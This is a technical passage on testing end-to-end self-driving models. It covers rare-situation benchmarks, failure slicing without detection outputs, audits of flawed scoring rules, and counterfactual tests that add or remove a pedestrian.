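End-to-end models map sensor data directly to a planned path. Some, including UniAD, still produce a list of detected objects along the way, so a tester can slice their misses as before. Others don't produce this list. For example, *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues, 2026) uses object detection and segmentation only to train a model and discards both before the model drives. Because such a model has no miss rate, a tester has to count driving failures instead of missed boxes, but can still sort the drives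 by metadata, such as pedestrians at night.

Several recent benchmarks do this for rare situations. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 segments of situations that each occur less than 0.03% of the time. It is open-loop and scores plans by the preferences of human raters. *nuReasoning* (2026) selects rare situations by their effect on driving, so a pedestrian in a risky position counts only if the recorded car clearly reacted, for instance by braking. Like a search for braking, this leaves out any pedestrian the driver failed to notice.

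NavSafe-∞ is a closed-loop benchmark with 280 safety-relevant scenarios in 28 categories. The benchmark's results are divided into four groups, one of which covers crashes with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users (*AutoAgent0*, 2026). In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), one model succeeded in 29.4% of the scenarios, or 31.1% with an added method for choosing between plans. Categories average only ten scenarios each, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

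The paired routes in Fail2Drive make better use of few examples because the location and traffic stay the same and only one element changes. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes. When a small group of pedestrians walked along the car's lane, a model called SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases, and its combined score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7. It often slowed down but described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. This suggests that the failure lies partly in recognizing pedestrians, which the collisions alone would not have shown. All of these tests were run in the CARLA simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to real roads.

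The scoring rules also need checking, because a wrong rule can create a weak slice just as a wrong label can. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human driving in difficult situations was reasonable, then compared their answers with the rule-based score from the second version of NAVSIM. The score separated reasonable from unreasonable driving only slightly better than chance, with 57.7 on a scale where guessing gives 50. For example, it penalizes a driver who has to leave the lane to pass an obstacle. The researchers picked situations in which the rules gave human drivers low marks, so the score probably does better in ordinary driving, but rare situations are where testers want to use it. A score can also be too lenient. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026), an audit of NAVSIM, a policy that drove blind ranked highest in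 cases where the scoring forgave failures that the reference drive shared.

A tester can get some information about perception by adapting Philion and colleagues' idea and comparing the model's plans for the same simulated scene with and without the pedestrian. If the plans differ, the model has responded to the pedestrian, even though it doesn't output detections. If they are the same, the model may have missed the pedestrian, or it may have correctly left the plan unchanged because no reaction was needed. The test is therefore most useful in scenes where any competent driver would have to brake.
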